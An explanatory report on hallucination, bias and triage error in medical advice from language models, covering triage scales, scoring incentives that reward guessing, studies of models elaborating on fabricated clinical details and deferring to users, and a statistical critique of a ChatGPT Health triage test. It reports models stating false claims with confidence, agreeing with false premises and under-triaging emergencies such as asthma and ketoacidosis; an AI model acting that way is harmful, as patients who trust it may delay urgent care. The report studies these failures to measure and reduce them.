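# Hallucination and bias in medical and triage advice from language models, and the safeguards against them

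## Medical and triage advice from language models: the terms needed

A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Patients and clinicians (doctors, nurses and other health professionals) now ask such systems what is wrong with a patient, what to do about it and how soon the patient needs care. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and a triage mistake can cause harm within hours. Wrong advice usually reads as fluently as right advice, so researchers need a separate term for each kind of error and agreed ways of counting them.

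### Who asks

Patients are by far the largest group. By OpenAI's own count, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). That total includes people who want to understand a lab result or build a healthier routine, so it gives little indication of how many are deciding whether to go to hospital.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is effectively triage. Use fell with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over. Only 5% of users thought the information unhelpful. Use is also growing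 quickly. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. In YouGov polling, however, only 8% of Americans turned first to an AI tool for health advice, compared with 24% who started with a search engine and 22% with a health professional.

Clinicians mostly use decision-support tools, software that helps them look up evidence, reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians had adopted at least one AI application in their practice. That figure covers AI of every kind, and much of the use was for paperwork. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. OpenEvidence, which runs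 a medical search engine for doctors, claimed in January 2026 that more than 40% of US physicians used its product daily. This is probably best read as an upper bound, since only 39% of physicians in the Association's survey, from the same weeks, used any AI for research summaries. OpenAI has a separate product for care teams, which it extended in November 2026 (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

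Emergency departments are mostly still testing language models for triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several models retrospectively on 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage, many of them about older kinds of model, and concluded that the evidence does not yet establish readiness for routine use. Telephone triage lines have adopted AI faster. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations, after a pilot in which the share of calls that went directly to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse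 triage line*).

### Two triage scales

In an emergency department, a nurse usually sorts patients soon after they arrive. A common tool for this is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels and which is the accepted standard according to *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*. The nurse works through a short series of questions:

- Does the patient need a life-saving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
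- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- Otherwise, how many kinds of resource will the patient probably need, counting things like blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.

Before assigning level 3, the nurse also checks the patient's vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level) and may move the patient up to level 2 if these signs are worrying. An ankle that needs an X-ray is level 4, and a sore throat that needs only an examination and a prescription is level 5.

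The ESI assumes that the patient is already in the building. Somebody at home with a phone has a different question, which is where to go and when. For that, researchers use a shorter scale. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a benchmark of triage advice, use four levels lettered A to D, running from monitoring at home to immediate emergency care. A typical scale of this kind looks like this:

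| Level | Advice to the patient |
| --- | --- |
| A | Stay at home, look after yourself, watch for changes |
| B | Book a routine appointment in the coming weeks |
| C | See a clinician within 24 to 48 hours |
| D | Go to an emergency department now |

The two scales run in opposite directions (1 is the most urgent ESI level, A the least urgent letter), and no simple rule converts one into the other. For example, a deep cut that needs stitches is only ESI level 4, because stitching counts as a single resource, but someone at home with that cut still has to go in for care that day.

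Judging whether advice is wrong requires a reference judgment of the right level, normally from a panel of doctors, but doctors also disagree. Three physicians judged each of the 78 cases in the set that Marimuthu and colleagues used, and 34 cases ended up with a split label covering two adjacent levels. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched either one. Of the 34 split cases, 28 were between C ("in a day or two") and D ("now"), so the reference is least certain at the boundary where a mistake is likely to do the most harm.

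### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage is a recommendation less urgent than the reference judgment calls for, and over-triage is a recommendation more urgent than it calls for. Marimuthu and colleagues calculate the rate of each by dividing the number of such cases by the total number of cases. An example with ten invented patients illustrates the calculation.

| Patient | Reference | Model's advice | Result |
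| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Itchy eyes and runny nose every spring | A | A | Correct |
| Mild ankle sprain, walking normally | A | B | Over-triage |
| Knee pain, unchanged for a year | B | B | Correct |
| Painful urination for two days, no fever | C | C | Correct |
| Earache and mild fever, otherwise well | C | D | Over-triage |
| Skin infection spreading slowly, no fever | C | B | Under-triage |
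| Crushing chest pain with sweating | D | D | Correct |
| Sudden facial droop and slurred speech | D | D | Correct |
| Asthma attack, inhaler no longer helping | D | C | Under-triage |
| Type 1 diabetes, vomiting, deep rapid breathing | D | C | Under-triage |

Accuracy here is 5 in 10, the under-triage rate is 3 in 10 (30%) and the over-triage rate is 2 in 10 (20%). The under-triage rate can also be calculated over emergencies alone. Four patients needed level D and the model assigned two of them a less urgent level, so it under-triaged 50% of emergencies. Both under-triage rates are correct. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) uses emergencies as the denominator when it reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health feature, under-triaged more than half of them.

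The mix of cases also affects the rates. Nobody can under-triage a level A patient or over-triage a level D one, so a test set full of emergencies leaves more room for under-triage than a set of coughs and sprains. The plain rates also don't measure the size of a mistake, so advising the asthma patient to stay at home would count as much as advising a visit tomorrow.

Under-triage and over-triage cause different harms, and to different people. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency departments, describes the contrast as one between scarce resources and patients who cannot wait. An under-triaged patient may lose the hours in which treatment works. An over-triaged patient loses some time and money, but also takes up staff and beds, which can delay care for someone else in the waiting room. The harm from over-triage is spread more thinly and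 is harder to trace.

Suppose that missing an emergency is twenty times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, and count a needless trip as one unit of harm. If the chance that a patient has an emergency is *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from sending the patient to hospital and 20*p* from keeping the patient at home. Sending the patient is better whenever 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1/21, or just under 5%. With that weighting, a good triage tool sends many people to hospital who turn out to be fine. The figure of twenty is made up, and reasonable people would choose other numbers, but almost any plausible ratio leads to the same conclusion.

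Ashour and El-Banna projected that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 emergency visits, but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These are modelled figures that depend on assumed thresholds, and no hospital has observed them. If the low ends of the two ranges go together and the high ends go together, there would be between three and four additional false alarms for each missed case avoided. That is a good trade if a missed case is considered twenty times as bad as a false alarm, but a poor one if it is considered only twice as bad.

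### Four kinds of error

Triage rates count wrong recommendations but don't show how the replies went wrong. It helps to distinguish four kinds of error, again using invented patients as examples.

Hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is false or not supported by the case or the sources. For example, a woman writes that she has had a headache for two days, and the reply mentions her raised blood pressure, which she has neither measured nor brought up. What counts as hallucination is partly a matter of choice. Marimuthu and colleagues use a check that flags any clinical detail absent from the patient's message, and they acknowledge that this can include reasonable inferences about how an illness might develop. A check this strict will find more hallucination than a looser one in the same answers.

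An error of omission is a failure to recommend a test, treatment or referral that the patient needed. For example, a man of 60 who has just learned that he has iron-deficiency anaemia asks a language model about iron tablets. The reply gives the dose, the side effects and advice on diet, but does not mention that a man of his age needs an investigation for bleeding in the gut, because such bleeding can be an early sign of cancer.

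Bias is a systematic change in advice caused by something that should not affect it, such as race, income, phrasing or a bystander's opinion. Suppose two women of the same age describe the same new tightness in the chest on climbing stairs, and one adds that she has no insurance. The model tells the insured woman to go to hospital today and suggests a routine appointment to the other. Lack of insurance may be a good reason to change where she goes, but it doesn't affect how soon she needs care. To count as systematic, the difference must persist over many such pairs, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions.

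The fourth kind, which has no settled name, is a sound assessment followed by the wrong recommendation. For example, a man reports a sudden headache, the worst of his life, that reached full strength within a minute. The reply correctly lists bleeding around the brain among the possible causes, but then advises him to rest and make an appointment if the pain has not gone by the end of the week.

Someone who checked each factual claim against the patient's message and a textbook would catch the imaginary blood pressure, but would accept the anaemia reply, in which every sentence is true, and would find the headache assessment correct. They would need to compare the answers given to both women to see the bias. Researchers have not often looked for bias. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies and found an analysis of bias in 18. Only nine of the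 78 examined a model in real clinical care.

### Confidence, abstention and over-trust

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. An overconfident model is right less often than its stated confidence implies.

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, or asking for missing information first. A model abstains when it responds to "my stomach hurts, should I worry?" by asking where the pain is and when it began.

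Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, a doctor shows automation bias by approving a machine's suggested dose that they would have questioned from a junior colleague.

### Two routes to the patient

Advice from a language model reaches a patient either directly or through a clinician, and the available safeguards depend on the route. When the advice comes directly, nobody with medical training checks it before the patient decides what to do. The patient chooses what to mention, often without knowing which details matter, and cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Any protection has to be built into the product, through the sources it draws on, the questions it must ask, the rules that make it recommend calling an ambulance, or the way it expresses doubt. The patient may also be unable to reach a clinician at the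 time. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside ordinary clinic hours.

On the other route, a clinician reads the model's output, can examine the patient and order tests, and is responsible for the result. The clinician's review adds a check and allows further safeguards, such as requiring the clinician to record a reason before accepting or rejecting the advice. It also introduces automation bias, where the clinician trusts the output too readily and checks it less carefully.

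In practice, the routes overlap. A voice agent on a nurse line talks to patients directly, with nurses backing it up. Many patients also consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor and don't mention it, so the doctor cannot correct any wrong advice they received. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them about it.

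## Why a model states wrong medical advice with confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next word, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Pretraining leaves the model unreliable on rare facts, and post-training often rewards it for guessing at them. Medical questions make this worse because the description of the case is usually incomplete and sometimes wrong.

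### Rare facts and plausible text

Much of the text a model predicts follows patterns, such as spelling, grammar and the usual layout of a discharge letter. These patterns recur millions of times, and models learn them almost perfectly. But no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, and hardly any connects a drug's name with the right dose for a child with kidney failure. A model can get such facts right only if its training text contained them often enough. Otherwise it still has to produce a next word, and the most likely words are other dates or doses.

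Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They use the language model as a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. Suppose there are *N* plausible false statements. The classifier accepts a statement as true if the model would write it with a probability above 1/*N*. They imagine testing this classifier on a half-and-half mixture of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, so that each false statement makes up 1/(2*N*) of the test. Any false statement that the classifier wrongly accepts therefore comes up at least twice as often in the model's own writing as in the test. A similar argument covers the true statements that it wrongly rejects, as long as the model's probabilities are roughly right overall. The result is:

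error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − small corrections

The corrections are small when the model is well calibrated and there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with dates. So writing true statements is harder than recognising them. When a model can tell true from false only by having memorised the facts, it will do badly at both tasks if it hasn't memorised them.

The theory also gives a minimum error rate for a pretrained model on arbitrary facts, which is the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that occur once indicates how many others the text never mentioned, just as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can infer that many remain unseen. By this reasoning, a model should rarely get the usual adult dose of paracetamol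 wrong, but it should make mistakes much more often about drug interactions that each appear in a single case report.

These results describe a model fresh from pretraining on text without errors. Real training text contains mistakes and superseded guidelines, which raise the rate of hallucination. But a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits make some hallucination unavoidable, while Kalai and colleagues blame training and testing practices that developers could change. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the model may decline to answer. A model that has to answer every question will sometimes be wrong, but developers can build one that is allowed to decline.

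### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models teaches it to guess. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

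Now add a penalty. Choose a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, still giving zero for "I don't know". The expected score from answering becomes:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This equals zero when *p* = *t* and is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
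| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, tested two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost three, GPT-5-mini would score about −46 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −210. Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

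Benchmarks don't train a model, but they affect how models behave, partly because developers choose data, methods and model versions by their scores. More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model tries out answers and a reward strengthens the good ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward which checks only whether the answer is right often worsens calibration and increases the rate of wrong answers in other kinds of problem. Many developers also train models on ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if those ratings favour long and confident replies, the model will shift towards detailed fabrication.

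Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can adjust its guessing to the stakes. They tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. The models kept guessing after the incentive had changed, so bad incentives at test time can't be the whole explanation.

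Having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed did help. When GPT-5 was not told of a penalty for errors, this check lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that deducted one point per error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

The scheme needs adapting for medicine. It treats all errors as equally bad, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and it treats "I don't know" as harmless. But someone with chest pain who gets that reply may well stay at home. Even a small chance of an emergency can justify sending the patient to hospital, so a model that did so only when 75% confident of an emergency would be dangerous. A high threshold does make sense for naming a dose, and a model below it should refer the patient to a pharmacist.

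### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model guesses wrong instead of declining, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

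These percentages are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the other 40, it would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times. A model's figure also falls if it declines questions that it would have got right. Even so, a range from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

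AA-Omniscience tests general knowledge, not clinical advice. A low hallucination rate on it is encouraging, but its short factual questions don't test how a model handles a mistaken referral note or a patient who forgot to mention a fever.

### Elaborating on a false detail

If a referral letter lists a raised level of a blood marker that doesn't exist, a model may explain what the raised level means and recommend treatment for it, whereas a careful doctor would ask what the test was.

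For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes (short descriptions of a patient), each containing one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease, and gave them to six models. On average, the models repeated or elaborated on the fabrication in 66% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 50% to 82%, according to EMARKETER's news summary, *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. A warning in the prompt that some of the information might be inaccurate cut the average to 44%. GPT-4o, which did best with the warning, fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not help. This would be expected if elaboration is already the most probable continuation, because less randomness would make the model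 choose it more reliably.

*New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on a false detail in the prompt in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 could therefore usually avoid the error when prompted to be cautious, but often didn't otherwise. Patients don't write such warnings, but a developer can add one to every conversation. The studies don't show how often a permanent warning would make a model doubt true details.

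*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) describes a related test in orthodontics, run in May and June 2026. Of the 100 questions, 45 contained something made up, such as a bracket system or a measurement index. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed any doubt in 42% of its answers to these questions, and Llama 3.3 in only 9%. The effect was much the same whether the made-up item was the subject of the question or was mentioned in passing alongside real products. Claude Opus 4.5 was the newest of the five models tested, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

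How much these tests reveal about ordinary use is debatable. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies, classes the 300-vignette test as not mimicking the real world because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Few patients invent a disease, but they do misremember drug names, and clinicians copy errors from one note to the next. A later study by an overlapping team came closer to these ordinary errors by inserting a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. It also used social-media posts and vignettes, and sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. Eyal Klang, its corresponding author, concluded that a claim's wording influenced the models more than its correctness did, as reported in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Larger models tended to be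 less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, another summary of the study.

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes that post-training also encourages models to agree with the user. This may contribute to the problem, because a false detail in the prompt resembles an opinion the user already holds.

### Filling gaps instead of asking

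Missing information causes at least as much trouble as false information. Auger and Scott (2026) tested this with simulated headache patients in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They built cases to fit the formal criteria for 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses, and had a small language model play each patient with a particular manner of speaking. A scripted doctor asked about up to 40 clinical features. Each transcript covered 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of these features, so they knew exactly what was missing. They then asked GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to suggest likely diagnoses, tests and drugs, and to say how soon the patient should be seen.

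With complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the true diagnosis in its list of possibilities 97.5% of the time. When histories were less complete, its list stayed at about 5.3 diagnoses and GPT-5-mini's became slightly shorter, whereas a cautious clinician would consider more possibilities. The models' advice also became less safe. The table gives the results for the most and least complete histories. Triage is unsafe if the model advises routine follow-up or self-management for a patient whose condition threatens life or sight.

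| Result | Model | Complete history | 20% of the history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered that it was inappropriate to decide on a test | GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe triage of emergencies | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 9.3% | 54.8% |

The most alarming result concerns subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. When a patient arrives more than 12 hours after the headache began, doctors usually need a lumbar puncture to check the spinal fluid for blood. When given 40% or less of the history, both models advised against the procedure every time, even in cases where they had listed the haemorrhage as a possibility. However, this result covers few patients. A thousand transcripts spread over 33 diagnoses include about 30 haemorrhages, of which perhaps a dozen had histories that short. The triage rates are more reliable, but they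 also appear to be based on about 40 emergencies at each level, and their confidence intervals are wide.

The response format matters as well. For tests, the models had an explicit option to say that it was inappropriate to decide, but they seldom took it. For triage, they had to choose among four levels of urgency and couldn't ask questions, so the high rates of unsafe triage show that they leaned towards less care, not that they refused to ask.

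Auger and Scott suggest that the models treated a symptom nobody had mentioned as one the patient didn't have. This is plausible, though their experiment did not test it. It fits the argument in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that training on next-word prediction makes a model's performance depend on how probable the text is, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Most text about headaches concerns harmless ones, so a model may assume that warning symptoms are absent when nobody mentions them.

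The simulation gave all 33 diagnoses equal weight, but in real life a headache with no other information is usually harmless. A model that favours common causes may therefore have the probabilities about right. Its mistake would then be failing to recommend urgent care, which even a small chance of bleeding around the brain justifies.

### Invented references and numbers

The theory of rare facts does not easily explain invented references, which are among the most familiar hallucinations. Authors, journals and databases repeat the details of a published paper many times, so a model ought to learn them well. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. References also have a very regular form, so a model can produce one that looks correct from a real surname, a likely journal and a recent year.

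Allaf and Ozcan searched two databases for the references that five models gave without access to search. They could not find 15.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's references or 48.9% of Llama 3.3's, and Llama gave more than three times as many references per answer. A reference missing from both databases may still exist, but when they checked by hand all 143 digital identifiers in the answers where no reference could be verified, they found that none were real.

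The results for numbers were milder. The researchers flagged 53 answers containing unsupported figures, such as the force to apply to a tooth. Two orthodontists judged that nine of these answers contained a wrong value, 36 were acceptable but unsourced, and eight could not be settled. Most of the unsupported figures were therefore reasonable, at least in orthodontics, but this is little reassurance for drug doses, where one misplaced decimal point can kill.

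### Taxonomies of medical hallucination

Researchers most often classify these failures by what the statement conflicts with. *Do No Harm* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) separates factuality errors, which are false, outdated or unverifiable, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or stray from what the user wrote. Kalai and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination. The distinction matters because looking things up can correct a wrong dose but may not help a model that misreads the patient's message. *Do No Harm* also counts incomplete answers as hallucinations, so its rates are not comparable with those of a study that counts only false statements.

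Allaf and Ozcan sort by content and then by what a clinician who believed the answer might do.

| Category | Consequence if believed |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment protocol that does not exist | Could change treatment |
| Outdated clinical claim | Could change treatment |
| Device that does not exist | Wastes time or money |
| Reference that cannot be traced | Makes the answer hard to check |
| Discovery credited to the wrong source | Makes the answer hard to check |
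| Number without support | Could change treatment, if the number is wrong |
| No expression of doubt about a false premise | Depends on the content |

The study's hallucination rate depended on what the researchers counted. By the broadest count, 89.8% of the 500 answers contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained one that could change treatment. Rates for individual models ranged from 73% to 100% on the broad measure and from 10% to 16% on the narrower one. Most of the difference between models on the broad measure came from references. The researchers drew up the consequence levels themselves, and nearly half their questions contained a trap, so neither percentage estimates how often an ordinary question gets a bad answer.

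### Why fluent prose carries no information about accuracy

People reasonably judge human advisers partly by how they talk, because someone who uses medical terms correctly has usually studied medicine. This doesn't hold for a language model, because pretraining teaches it grammar, terminology and a professional tone almost perfectly, whether or not it has learned the particular fact.

Good writing helps a reader identify right answers only if wrong answers tend to be written worse. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If half of the wrong answers read badly and the other 90 answers read well, a reader who trusts only the well-written ones is right 80 times out of 90, or 89% of the time. If all 100 read equally well, the reader is right only 80% of the time. Specific detail isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific,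 such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. An exact dose in milligrams can also be a guess.

Allaf and Ozcan found no detectable difference in error rate between answers that expressed doubt and answers that did not. Leaving aside two wrong numbers that came with an invented protocol, they found one wrong number in the 57 answers that expressed some doubt and six in the 443 that expressed none. Seven errors are too few to settle whether expressed doubt signals a mistake. Agreement between repeated answers does give some indication of whether an answer is right, as the two-answer check showed, but someone who reads a single reply cannot see it.

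Other users' opinions don't help patients find an accurate chatbot. Ogundoyin and colleagues examined medical chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's store. Among the 1,000 most popular, the number of conversations had almost no correlation with a score for factual accuracy (−0.03), and reviews were no better a guide. The score came from automated grading of repeated answers to a single exam-style case, so it is only a rough measure of any one chatbot's accuracy.

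## How often triage and treatment advice is wrong, and how harmful

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and within weeks about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Two days after the launch, a Mount Sinai team began testing whether the tool told patients to seek care soon enough. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February. Its headline finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure is accurate but based on very few cases.

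### The ChatGPT Health test

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, such as a sore throat with a mild fever or a growing mole. Each had two versions. One gave only the symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. That made 60 vignettes. The researchers then varied four details that should not affect how urgently someone needs care:

- whether the prompt described the patient as Black
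- whether the patient was a man or a woman
- whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms
- whether something stood in the way of getting care, such as a lack of insurance or transport

Two options for each detail give 16 variants of every vignette, and so 960 answers.

Every prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, choose one letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

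Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct level for each vignette. They settled on a single level for half the vignettes, which the researchers called clear cases, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest, the edge cases. ChatGPT Health's results on the clear cases were as follows.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
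| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor in 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

All the errors at level A were on the cautious side. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of these patients when it had only their symptoms, and 34% when it also had test results. Most people at home have no test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Some of these errors are debatable. In one level A scenario, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of 32 answers recommended more than watching it at home, as plenty of doctors would.

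### What the emergency figure rests on

The two emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The number of under-triaged answers differed greatly between the two.

| Scenario | Symptoms only | With test results | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 |

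Of the 33 errors, 28 involved one patient with asthma. All 33 recommended level C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. The team ran these tests on 27 January, and OpenAI may have changed the model by then. If all six emergencies count equally, the under-triage rate is 33 in 192, or 17%. Both 17% and 52% depend on which emergencies the researchers wrote, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users.

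ChatGPT Health caught the most obvious emergencies every time but missed one that was still developing. These results support a narrower claim than the one Isaac Kohane of Harvard made in Mount Sinai's announcement, that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes".

There is a further statistical problem, which is that 64 answers about two patients carry much less information than 64 answers about 64 patients. The 16 variants of a vignette share the same symptoms, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too. The usual correction is to calculate an effective sample size:

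effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number of answers per vignette, and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to one vignette are. If they are no more alike than answers to different vignettes, *ρ* is 0 and all 64 answers count. If they are always identical, *ρ* is 1 and the effective sample size is 4, one for each vignette. The four counts in the table above (15, 13, 0 and 5 out of 16) give a *ρ* of about 0.62:

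64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62) ≈ 6

With 64 independent answers, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 52% would be about 12 percentage points either way. With six, it is about 40, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 12% to 92%. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the four vignettes describe only two patients, who were not chosen at random. One of the journal's reviewers made the same point, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed in their published reply.

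The small sample makes the error rate uncertain, but the individual answers were still wrong. The patient with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) was 23, had type 1 diabetes, and reported thirst, frequent urination and mild nausea. The blood tests met the formal criteria for DKA. One answer was level C, on the grounds that the pattern was "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and the patient was not in obvious severe distress. Another read, "Because DKA can escalate, you should get medical evaluation soon." Both assessments were sound, but the recommendations were wrong because even mild DKA needs emergency treatment.

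Several of the ketoacidosis answers cited normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. ChatGPT Health never made this mistake when it had only the symptoms, so the normal results may have contributed to it. The asthma answers also listed good signs, repeatedly noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. That patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and in one version had raised carbon dioxide in the blood, a warning that breathing may soon fail.

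### Reassuring relatives, race and gender

The remark from a friend or relative tests for anchoring. It had no significant effect in the clear cases. In the edge cases, the recommendation moved away from its usual level in 32 of 240 answers with the remark (13%) and in 8 of 240 without it (3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is larger because it compares variants of the same vignette, which removes the differences between vignettes.

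The odds ratio of 11.7 is for changes in the advice, not mistakes. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, whereas one would expect nearly all of them to be if reassurance made the model less cautious. Most of the shifts probably also stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Of all 480 edge-case answers, only 3 fell below the lower acceptable level and about 15 went above the higher one. At least 22 of the 40 shifts must therefore have ended on an acceptable level, and at least 18 of the 21 downward shifts still met the physicians' minimum. The effect isn't trivial, though, because most edge cases lay between levels C and D, where the physicians themselves couldn't settle on one answer.

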